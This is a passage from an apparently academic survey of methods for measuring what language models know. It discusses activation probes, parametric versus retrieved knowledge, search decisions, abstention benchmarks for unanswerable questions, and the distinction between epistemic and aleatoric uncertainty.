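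*Inside-Out* compares its probe with the model's output probabilities, but not with a classifier that sees only the text. Training such a classifier on the same 2,000 questions would be the most direct test. An easier test would be to add a wrong candidate answer that is the gold answer to a different question of the same type, such as another bus company, and count how often the probe ranks it first. If that happened in close to 9% of questions, the paper's result would be weak evidence of knowledge.

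### Whose knowledge the probe reads

A probe can also succeed because of information that any model's activations would contain. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*. They used a model's own activations, or those of a different model reading the same question, to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. But the three models they compared were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success will largely predict another's.

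The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% when the questions were factual and none when they were mathematical. This is good evidence that activations contain a little information specific to what a model has stored. The probes used only the question, so the study doesn't test the ranking of answers, but the same design would work for *Inside-Out*. One could rank Gemma's candidate answers with a probe on Llama and look at facts that only one of the two models can recall.

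*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small effect. Activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based predictor, a difference within the noise. The gain was larger, at 7.4 points, for predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up. This makes sense because the model itself produces the refusal, while the correctness of an answer also depends on facts outside the model.

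A probe may also be detecting recall rather than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong but comes from a real and strong association. To find such errors, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 errors depended heavily on the subject and 7,381 did not. Error-detection methods had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the errors that didn't depend on the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on those that did, which at the lower end is no better than guessing.

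This makes it risky to treat a probe's output as a measure of truth. It also suggests a weakness in *Inside-Out*, since a probe that detects associations would score both "Chicago" and "Honolulu" highly for Obama's birthplace. The wrong answer "BMW" has a similar association, because B58 is the name of a BMW engine, and the probe still got that question right. But Gekhman and colleagues picked that example as an illustration. Calculating K separately for questions whose wrong answers are strongly associated with the subject would show how often the probe scores the correct answer higher.

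### Whether the internal support is stable

*Inside-Out* used one wording per question, so it didn't test whether a good ranking survives a change of wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that the separation between true and false statements often doesn't survive such changes. They altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the results don't just reflect probes trained on the original wording failing on the new one. On a simple true-or-false dataset with its original wording, two kinds of probe and P(True) all reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three got worse as the text became less like ordinary writing, and P(True) declined fastest. The same happened on exam questions that the model had answered correctly.

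Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measure stability for each fact. Their benchmark has 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, and 76,766 queries that change the wording, format, context or language but keep the answer. They record the activations just before the model starts to answer and measure how far these move from their position for the original question. Some of the movement is the same for every item. A switch to French, for example, shifts them all in a similar way. The researchers estimate this common shift from other items and remove it, then divide what remains by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. Calling the result *d*, they define

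Latent state stability = 1 ÷ (1 + d)

taking the median of *d* over the kinds of change and averaging over the last quarter of the network's layers. A value of 1 means no movement. At 0.5, an item has moved as far as the typical distance to a different item.

With changed queries, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still correctly answered 83.8% of the more stable items it had first gotten right, and 66.3% of the less stable ones. The stability score came from kinds of change other than the one tested, so this is a fair test of whether stability predicts accuracy. Larger and more accurate models weren't consistently more stable across the 16 tested. Between the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while average stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

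The measure's added value is less clear. The common shift accounted for 93.2% to 95.8% of the squared movement. The rest added only 1.20 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) to predictions of which answers would change, after the researchers controlled for the model, the type of question and the type of change. Famous facts may be both more stable and easier to recall, which a comparison of equally famous facts would test. The ranking of models by stability also changed considerably when the researchers used the raw activations or only the last layer, so a single model's score depends on technical choices.

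### Information that can be read but isn't used

As *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out, a successful probe proves only that information is available in the activations. The model may not use it. This is easy to see in the last layer, where the activations form a long vector **h**. The margin between two possible tokens is the product **u** · **h**, where **u** is a fixed vector in the network's weights. A probe computes a similar product **w** · **h**, but training can set **w** to any vector. If **w** is at right angles to **u**, the information along **w** can be perfectly readable and still have no effect on which of the two tokens scores higher. Earlier layers have more ways to pass information on, but later layers may still leave some of it unused.

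Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained networks with only two layers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested the current position was, yet removing the direction that carried this information barely changed accuracy. Accuracy depended mainly on a single link from each closing bracket back to its opening partner. Cutting that link lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014. Further tests suggested that the readable directions did help to establish the link, so calling them "unused" may be too strong even in this simple case.

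To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Shi and colleagues gave a model a reworded question and replaced the activations before the answer with those from the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% for activations from a different question of the same type. Activations in these layers clearly affect the answer, but they are so close to the output that they may already contain the answer the model is about to give. If so, the experiment transfers a chosen answer more than stored knowledge. At 40% to 50% of the network's depth, the two rates were nearly the same, at 38% and 36%.

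*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used a model's activations to identify which of several listed answers the model recognised as correct, even when a prompt had told it to answer wrongly. This worked 70% to 87% of the time across eight models, compared with 28% to 40% for questions the models couldn't answer. Adding the same signal to a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model can therefore respond to the signal, although Dingeto couldn't show that the model needs it.

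Gekhman and colleagues ran no such intervention in *Inside-Out*, and their definition requires only that some score computed from the activations ranks the answers well. If strengthening the probe's direction made Gemma answer "Volvo Buses" without also making it accept the names of other bus companies, that would be good evidence that Gemma has the fact in a form it can use. Without such a test, the probe's 8/8 result shows that a trained classifier can find the right answer with the help of Gemma's activations, which is a weaker claim than that Gemma knows the answer.

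## Knowledge in the parameters and knowledge in the context

Gemma 2 9B answers "BMW" when asked who makes the Volvo B58, but it would almost certainly answer "Volvo Buses" if the prompt included the bus's Wikidata entry. The weights are the same in both cases, but the model bases its probabilities on different text. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) separates P(a | q), the probability of answer *a* given only question *q*, from P(a | q, c), its probability when the prompt also contains a context *c*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, uses a search program to find documents and add them to the prompt.) A closed-book test measures only P(a | q), so a question that is unknown on that test can be known when the prompt includes a source.

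Information that reaches a model through its prompt, retrieved documents or tools is non-parametric knowledge. It can be newer than the training data, but the model loses it once the text leaves the context. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores models separately on internal knowledge, on search and on keeping to a given document. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the right level of confidence to 48.7% of scientific statements when it relied on memory and to 89.3% when it had evidence from an online search.

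Text in a model's context may come from its own weights, as when it thinks before answering. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, had ChatGPT write background documents from memory for questions people had typed into Google. These documents raised LLaMA2's score from 16.6% to 33.4%, but ChatGPT's own score fell from 33.4% to 32.2%. The documents gave LLaMA2 information from another model's weights, but they contained nothing new for ChatGPT.

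### From elicitation to supply

The table below takes one fact, that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District in Belize, and adds more to the prompt at each step.

| Step | Example | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | Which town is the capital of Toledo District? | That the answer is a town, which counts against Belmopan, a city |
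| Similar questions | Four other places with their capitals, then the bare question | The expected form of the answer |
| Passage without the answer | "Toledo is the southernmost district of Belize. Its capital, on the Caribbean coast, is" | The country and the location |
| Passage with the answer | "The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda", then the bare question | The answer |

Researchers measuring stored knowledge stop at different steps in the table. Kim and colleagues allow paraphrases, new instructions and new decoding settings. SliCK also uses similar questions, and WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model can complete the original passage. Going further down the table finds more stored facts but makes it more likely that the prompt supplied part of the answer.

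Only the last step states the answer, but earlier steps can also supply information. A workable rule is that a prompt supplies information to the extent that it would also help a model that had never learned the fact. The passage without the answer may help a model recall the capital, but it may also let a model that knows only the coastal towns of Belize make a good guess. Where elicitation turns into supply therefore depends on what else the model knows. Answer options raise the same problem. One method that Kim and colleagues tested ranks a list of candidate answers, and they concede that a list containing the correct answer can supply it.

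To check their paraphrases for hints, they calculated how much each one changed the log probability of the correct answer:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

A is the correct answer, Q the original question and V the paraphrase. The values centred near zero, both for errors that some paraphrase corrected and for errors that none corrected. An average near zero doesn't rule out an effect from individual paraphrases, because the few that produced a correct answer may be the ones that raised its probability.

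ΔI also can't distinguish elicitation from supply, since both make the correct answer more probable. Its size doesn't help either. If a model already gives "Punta Gorda" a probability of 0.5, even a passage that states the answer can raise the natural logarithm of that probability by at most 0.69. A paraphrase that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 has a ΔI of 2.3, although the model will still almost always be wrong. A better test would also calculate ΔI for a model that can't have learned the fact, for example because its training ended too early. Any rise in that model's probability for the answer would have to come from the prompt.

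### What supporting documents change

Xiao and colleagues applied KScope to each question twice, once closed-book and once with a document, so that every question received two statuses. They used the same nine models as before and four datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hemonc | 6,212 comparisons of cancer treatments | Abstracts of medical papers |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 medical research questions | Abstracts of medical papers |
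| NQ | 3,596 Google queries | Wikipedia pages |
| HotpotQA | 6,119 questions that combine several facts | Only the relevant sentences from Wikipedia |

Every document contained evidence for the correct answer, so the experiment tests only how well models use good sources. Adding the documents raised the share of consistent correct statuses for every model on every dataset, most on HotpotQA and least on Hemonc. The share was lower on the medical datasets both with and without documents. The documents also narrowed the gaps between models.

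In some cases, adding a document also made a model appear to guess more. The "absent" status became more common for the 3B version of Qwen-2.5 on PubMedQA and for the Gemma-2 models on NQ. Xiao and colleagues think long documents are the likely cause, which fits the large gains on HotpotQA, where models saw only the relevant sentences. But KScope also assigns "absent" when most responses are invalid, so these models may have ignored the answer format when given a long document, rather than guessed. Reporting which of the four tests produced the status would distinguish guessing from invalid responses.

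The researchers then used eleven features of the questions and documents to predict whether a document would move a question to consistent correct status. The features included measures of difficulty, such as length and readability; relevance, such as the overlap in wording between question and document; and familiarity, meaning how predictable the text was to the model. The document's length and entropy were among the most important features for every starting status. A feature's importance to the prediction doesn't show that it caused the model to change its answer.

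An experiment that rewrote the documents gives better evidence about causes. GPT-4o's plain summaries were shorter than the original documents but worked less well, so length can't be the whole explanation. Summaries that also had to keep all the information and the question's key words worked better than the originals, except when the model had consistently given the same wrong answer. For those questions, it helped more to name the source and tell the model to trust it over its own memory. Combining both methods raised the success rate by an average of 4.3 points across Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o. The study didn't test the source's name and the instruction separately, and it didn't include false documents, which the instruction might make models more likely to accept.

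### When the document and the weights disagree

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A document can contradict the model's stored knowledge, two documents can contradict each other, or the stored knowledge can itself be inconsistent, so that the model answers differently when a question is reworded.

Studies of the first kind have produced very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their stored answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed the document 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped one name for another in existing passages, while the 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, which is plausible, although the studies also used different models. It also cites a result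 for a newer model, GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on tasks that called for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible conflicting text.

A model is sometimes right to follow a document over what it learned in training, since the world may have changed since then. But models seem to resist correction where they need it most. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade with documents when a fact changes over time or is disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did.

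A model that repeats a false claim from a document hasn't lost the correct fact, because the document doesn't change the weights. To find out what the model has stored, researchers need to ask again without the document. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* prompts the model for its stored answer while the document is still visible, and acknowledges that this isn't a closed-book answer. Examining the network's internals isn't yet an easy alternative. Earlier research identified attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that seemed to favour either memory or context. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, later work found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

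### Documents and a model's judgement of what it knows

Ren and colleagues conclude that retrieval makes models better at judging what they know. They asked each model in one prompt whether it could answer a question and in another to answer it, with and without ten documents. The models were free to ignore the documents. The last two columns below can be calculated from the rates they published for GPT-4 in 2023:

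| Documents | Correct answers | Judged answerable, among questions it got right | Judged answerable, among questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 96% | 79% |
| Containing the answer | 53.6% | 94% | 73% |
| Closely related, without the answer | 21.6% | 56% | 62% |
| Loosely related, without the answer | 24.4% | 39% | 39% |
| Random | 34.4% | 47% | 19% |

Random documents barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but raised the share of questions it judged unanswerable from 15.2% to 71.4%. Closely related documents harmed its answers most, and its judgements then did not usefully predict which answers would be wrong. The judgements seem to depend at least partly on whether the documents look useful, and not only on what GPT-4 could answer.

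Ordinary search results had mixed effects. The measure d′ shows how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. ChatGPT's d′ rose from 0.45 to 0.81 when it received documents from the better of two search programs, while GPT-4's fell from 0.94 to 0.80, a difference that could be chance. ChatGPT became more confident when it received documents it had written itself, declining 7.4% of questions instead of 57.4%, but its accuracy did not improve.

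The models also marked their own answers as correct or wrong after giving them, and the claimed improvement looks largest here. LLaMA2's marking accuracy rose from 46.7% to 73.1% with retrieved documents. But it marked only 5.2% of its answers as correct when 33.4% were, and marking every answer as wrong would have been about 67% accurate.

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect of irrelevant documents in a newer model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They sorted questions with SliCK's categories and treated HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions as ones the model should answer. Without any documents, the model refused none of these questions. With ten irrelevant documents, it refused 35.5%. With ten documents, one of which contained the answer, it again refused none. The knowledge in the weights was the same throughout,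 so a refusal in a system with retrieval is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

Their remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty first without documents, then measure how much the documents change it. The system can use the closed-book answer when the model seems to know it. In the test with only irrelevant documents, this reduced wrongful refusals to 28.2%, compared with 77.0% for a method that measured uncertainty only with the documents. Both methods depend on thresholds chosen on similar questions, so they might do less well with a realistic mixture of documents.

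### Deciding when to search

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) proposed an early rule for when to retrieve documents. It introduced PopQA, about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. Adding one retrieved passage corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The passage contained the answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and 14% of the cases where it hurt. Since GPT-3 did much better on popular subjects, the researchers retrieved text only for subjects below a popularity threshold. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best method without a threshold. The rule relies on the subject's popularity, so the model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge.

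Many newer systems let the model decide whether to search. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they got wrong than on those they got right. The paper takes this as a sign that the models partly anticipate their failures. But hard questions could lead to both more searching and more errors. A more direct test would compare the model's decision to search with its answer to the same question without search.

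*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer or needed more information. Allowing up to ten searches raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the other half, the share of responses that correctly withheld an answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

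The content of the retrieved documents matters more. o4-mini withheld an answer 89.4% of the time when the documents contained only signs that a question was unanswerable, but 16.3% of the time when they contained only misleading support for an answer. Documents showing that a question is unanswerable are rare, since people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. Adding ten artificial ones per question to the collection raised the average across six models by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search program often ranked them too low.

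Training can also weaken the link between searching and not knowing. *SAAS* (2026) rewarded a model only for correct final answers, and the model learned to search by default, even when its stored knowledge was sufficient. *BAPO* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made search agents more accurate on complex questions but worse at recognising their limits. If searching carries no penalty, checking a known fact is sensible, so a search is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

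*BAPO* also points out that the boundary of a search agent depends on its weights, its planning and what it retrieves. But better sources don't always move that boundary much. When Xie and colleagues replaced current Wikipedia with noisy web text that excluded Wikipedia, average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, though the cost per correct response, counting tokens and searches, rose to about 3.6 times its previous level. A report that a model "knows" an answer with search should therefore name the source and the number of searches allowed.

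## Questions unknown to one model and questions unknown to everyone

The maker of the Volvo B58 bus is a model-specific unknown for Gemma 2 9B, because the model can't answer the question but a quick search would. The number of planets in the universe is a universal unknown, because no search can find it. To test whether models admit ignorance, researchers can collect questions that nobody can answer and use the same list for every model, or they can test a particular model and label the questions it fails, which gives a list for that model only. They describe results on both kinds of list as evidence that a model knows its limits, but doing well on each kind may depend on different abilities.

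### Collecting questions that nobody can answer

For SelfAware, Yin and colleagues gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts judged each question independently, and the researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. They took 2,337 answerable questions from three older collections, SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. To pick the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions, they used SimCSE, which scores how similar two sentences are.

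Amayuelas and colleagues wanted enough questions to train models as well as test them, so they paid crowd workers to write new ones. Each worker received a category with examples, wrote a question that fitted it and explained why nobody could answer it. Three workers then voted on each question's category. The dataset, KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions), has 3,437 unknown questions in six categories. The researchers used SimCSE to match these with 3,447 known questions from the same three collections that SelfAware uses.

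| KUQ category | Questions | Example | What would make it answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 676 | How do you describe happiness? | Nothing, because the answer depends on the person |
| Future unknown | 659 | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? | Waiting |
| Ambiguous | 577 | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? | Knowing which watermelon |
| Counterfactual | 568 | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? | Nothing that anyone could check |
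| False assumption | 520 | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? | Correcting the assumption |
| Unsolved problem | 437 | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? | A discovery |

Only the questions about the future and unsolved problems, 32% of the total, clearly ask for something that nobody has found out yet. The others call for different responses. A model should respond to the watermelon question by asking for clarification, and it can object to the false assumption in the Detroit question only if it knows that Detroit wasn't chosen.

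SelfAware's unanswerable questions are just as mixed. Of the 100 that Yin and colleagues examined, 27% were matters of personal preference, 25% lacked a scientific consensus, 23% were philosophical, 15% required imagining the future and 10% had "too many variables". In their example of the last kind, John earns 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, and the question is how long the money would last if he spent 3 or 5 dollars a week. This question does have an answer, since the money would last eight weeks at 3 dollars a week and just under five at 5 dollars.

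*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts such questions more carefully. It leaves out SelfAware because that dataset doesn't label its questions by type, and it drops KUQ's counterfactuals because speculating may be a better response to them than declining to answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) objects to all such categories because they describe the question and stay the same for every model, so they can't explain why a particular model fails to answer.

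### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Both original studies detected uncertainty by comparing each response with a list of sentences that express it. Yin and colleagues then calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that received an uncertain response with the share of uncertain responses that were to unanswerable questions. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 75.5% and two volunteers averaged 84.9%, each on 100 questions. A model that expressed uncertainty about every question would score 47% on the full dataset. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 30 unanswerable questions, so the gap between GPT-4 and the volunteers could be due to chance.

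For KUQ, Amayuelas and colleagues reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of unknown questions as it wrongly flags among known ones. Guessing gives a rate of 0.5, and lower is better. GPT-4 scored 0.251, the chat version of Llama-2 70B scored 0.318, and the base version, without chat training, scored 0.488. Fine-tuning on KUQ lowered the 13B chat model's rate from 0.451 to 0.252, about the same as GPT-4's.

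By 2025, models did well on some kinds of unanswerable question and badly on others. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The models scored nearly perfectly on a small set of known unknowns from the benchmark BIG-Bench, but much lower on questions with false premises or missing details. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of the questions with unknown answers and 53% of those with a false premise.

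Models trained to reason did worse. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on an average of 71% of the questions that called for it, compared with 43% for s1.1, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. These figures come from a judge model that agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Its prompt included the correct label for each question, which may have made it more likely to count a response as an abstention when abstaining was correct. The comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the individual scores.

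Studies also differ on which questions are hardest. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) used the same categories for questions from KUQ and a fact-checking dataset. GPT-4.1 handled 84.5% of the false premises correctly and 27.6% of the questions with missing context. Questions with unknown answers were among the hard ones in this study, with scores between 63.8% and 71.9% across the models tested.

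In 2026, small open models still often answered questions when they should have abstained. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured whether a model was about to answer or abstain by comparing the logits of the most likely first tokens of each kind of response. Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions in KUQ and two reading-comprehension datasets. On SelfAware, these models and two larger ones chose correctly between answering and abstaining 54% to 75% of the time. Answering every question would have scored 69% if the test kept the dataset's proportion of answerable questions.

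Results on a dataset's unanswerable questions mean little without results on its answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which a model could raise to 100% by refusing everything. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it was expected to answer. Qwen3.5-9B was far more useful, since it abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and on only 6% of those it was expected to answer.

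### Questions that no model can have learned

Researchers can also construct questions whose answers can't be in the training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, did this for UnknownBench, so they didn't have to test any model first or choose a threshold. The benchmark has three parts, each with a control group of answerable questions:

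- NEC has 2,078 questions about invented animals, foods, medicines and other things, made by putting made-up names into templates.
- FalseQA has 4,730 questions, half of which assume a false relation between real things.
- RefuNQ takes real Google queries and replaces a random noun in each with an invented one.

The table shows how often some models of 2023 refused to answer:

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
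|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.1% | 12.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude 2 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, chat version | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, base version | 7.4% | 7.1% |

The base version of Llama-2 refused both groups almost equally often, so its refusals were practically uninformative. Instruction-tuned models did better, but even GPT-4 answered about a third of the unanswerable questions. *Stick to What You Know* still used UnknownBench in 2026 to test how fine-tuning affects refusals.

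*DeclineCraft* (2026) uses real events instead. Its unanswerable questions depend on web pages published after the models' training data ended, so people can look up the answers but a closed-book model shouldn't have them. Without retrieval, GPT-5 mini abstained on 43.0% of these questions and Gemini 3 Flash on 3.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 45.0% with thinking off and 6.7% with it on, which fits the finding that reasoning makes models more likely to answer. Across models, nearly a third of the responses denied the premise of the question.

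Even a strict date limit doesn't guarantee that a model will fail these questions. GPT-OSS 120B, whose published cut-off is earlier than all the pages, scored 19.8%. It probably guessed or inferred some of the answers.

### Testing one model and labelling what it fails

Cheng and colleagues built their "I don't know" dataset from TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions. As in the test set, a question counted as known only if all ten responses sampled from Llama-2-7b-chat contained the correct answer. They trained the model to answer known questions with one of its own correct responses and all other questions with a fixed refusal sentence. The model therefore learned to refuse based on its own record of correct answers rather than the type of question.

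They measured success with a "truthful rate", the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly refused. On the TriviaQA test questions, the rate was 66.9% with a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know" and 74.8% after fine-tuning on the labels. The best method sampled ten responses, used a second trained model to pick one, and reached 79.0%.

These gains look less impressive beside a model that refuses every question. Such a model would have a truthful rate of 55.0% on TriviaQA, because 55.0% of the questions are labelled unknown. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries not used in training, it would score 75.4%, while the best trained version reached 72.3%. A user would still prefer the trained versions because they answer some questions, but the truthful rate doesn't reflect this.

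The threshold affects the score too. Cheng and colleagues found that a stricter definition of "known" made the model more truthful, but the scoring rules may account for part of the gain. Suppose the model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten. Under the strictest threshold, the question counts as unknown, so a correct answer and a refusal both count as truthful. Under a looser threshold, the question counts as known, and only a correct answer counts as truthful.

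Labels of this kind apply only to the model they were made for. After the same fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B answered 57.8% of the test questions correctly, while only 45.1% had been known to the 7B model. At least 12.7% of the questions, or about 1,440, were therefore unknown to the small model but answerable by the large one. Training the large model on the small one's labels would teach it to refuse questions it could answer.

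Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on another model's labels. Llama-2 7B had a truthful rate of 74.8% after training on its own labels, 69.0% with labels from Mistral-7B and 61.9% with labels from Baichuan2-7B. The other models' label sets also contained more refusals, which made Llama-2 7B more cautious in general. The experiment can't separate the effect of these extra refusals from that of the mismatch in knowledge, but training sets with equal shares of refusals could.

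### What the wording gives away

A model could do well on SelfAware or KUQ without drawing on its knowledge, because a question's wording can reveal that it is unanswerable. For example, a question about the best stock of the next decade is about the future, and a question about happiness has no single answer. Choosing known questions with similar meanings may not remove such clues. By contrast, the wording of "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" doesn't indicate that Gemma lacks the answer, because the same template also produces questions that Gemma gets right.

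A model that does well on universal unknowns may therefore still do badly on obscure facts. The results of Cheng and colleagues provide one test of this. The table shows the share of questions labelled unknown that Llama-2-7b-chat refused, calculated from their published rates. The invented entities are artificial creatures from the ALCUNA benchmark.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Invented entities |
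|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 54% | 55% | 92% |
| Fine-tuning on its own labels | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| Preference training on its own labels | 70% | 61% | 98% |

The prompting results are strong evidence that a model can be good at refusing questions about invented things and still miss many ordinary gaps in its knowledge. Part of the difference comes from the strict labels, since the "unknown" TriviaQA questions include some that the model usually gets right. Training on ordinary gaps carried over to invented entities, and less well to Natural Questions. But the fine-tuned model also refused 43% of the TriviaQA questions it had known, so it had partly just become more likely to refuse.

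The more important test goes in the other direction, training a model on questions nobody can answer and testing it on questions that it can't answer but others can. Amayuelas and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on SelfAware, where the equal error rate of the 13B chat model fell from 0.419 to 0.232. But SelfAware's unanswerable questions are similar in kind to KUQ's, and its answerable ones come from the same three collections. The result therefore shows transfer between two similar datasets, which a model could achieve by learning the style of unanswerable questions.

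Another of their experiments comes closer. Three copies of Llama-2-7b-chat debated answerable multiple-choice questions, with and without fine-tuning on KUQ. With fine-tuning, the copies expressed uncertainty in 11% of their responses to MMLU questions, up from 7% without it, and their final answers were more accurate. This suggests that some of the training carried over, but the averages don't show whether the added uncertainty was about answers that were wrong.

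Nguyen and colleagues found a small group of network components, typically about 5% of the total, whose removal or amplification changed whether the model answered or abstained. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A classifier using this group's activations raised accuracy by 12.2 points and also improved results on SelfAware.

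Models contain signals that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as a failure of control rather than knowledge. But those signals may only reflect the type of question. The researchers' claims also cover only unanswerable inputs, not wrong answers to answerable questions. A good next step would be to apply their classifier to questions from a single Wikidata template, half of which the model can answer, so that the wording differs only in the subject's name.

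*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) replaces the correct option in each question about Arctic science with a wrong one, leaving the question's wording unchanged. A model that knows the answer should notice that it is missing and abstain. With the correct option present, eight recent models abstained on between 0.0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) and 63.0% (ChatGPT Astra) of questions. Removing the correct option raised these rates by at most 11.1 percentage points. How often a model abstains therefore seems to depend much more on its general willingness to abstain than on whether a correct answer is available. But a model that never knew the answer couldn't notice that it was missing, so the small increases may partly reflect gaps in knowledge.

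Some developers train models to abstain according to the type of question. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes open models whose training data keeps the answers to questions about general and clearly dated facts. The answer is replaced with a marker for "I don't know" if the question depends on a particular source, such as the calories in a product, or asks for current information without giving a date. This should teach a model to recognise vague and outdated questions. It doesn't teach the model to decline a clear question about an obscure fact, and may even encourage it to guess, because such questions keep their answers whether or not the model knows them.

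### Separating the knowable from the unknowable

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem in single tokens of ordinary text. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is essentially one correct continuation, so a model's uncertainty about the next token is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are equally good. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and no amount of training would remove it.

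Nobody has the true probabilities of all possible continuations, so they used a larger model as a stand-in:

1. Run a small and a large model on Wikipedia articles written after their training data ended.
2. Keep the places where the small model is uncertain, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. This is about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens.
3. Label the uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy is close to zero, and aleatoric if it is also between 2 and 3 bits.
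4. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the probe had an AUC of 0.94 when the large model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. The small model's entropy alone gave 0.54. The probe's AUC was 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary debates and online forums. The task was easier than a real application because it left out intermediate cases. Including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75% with the 65B model.

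They also tried a method that needs no training. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, it gives the model the prompt followed by that token, then the prompt again. The first copy acts as a hint, as if another document had supplied the answer. The model should copy the hint if it lacks a fact, but not if the prompt has many good continuations. This gave an AUC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B. It failed on Pythia, another family of models, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54, so it isn't a general solution.

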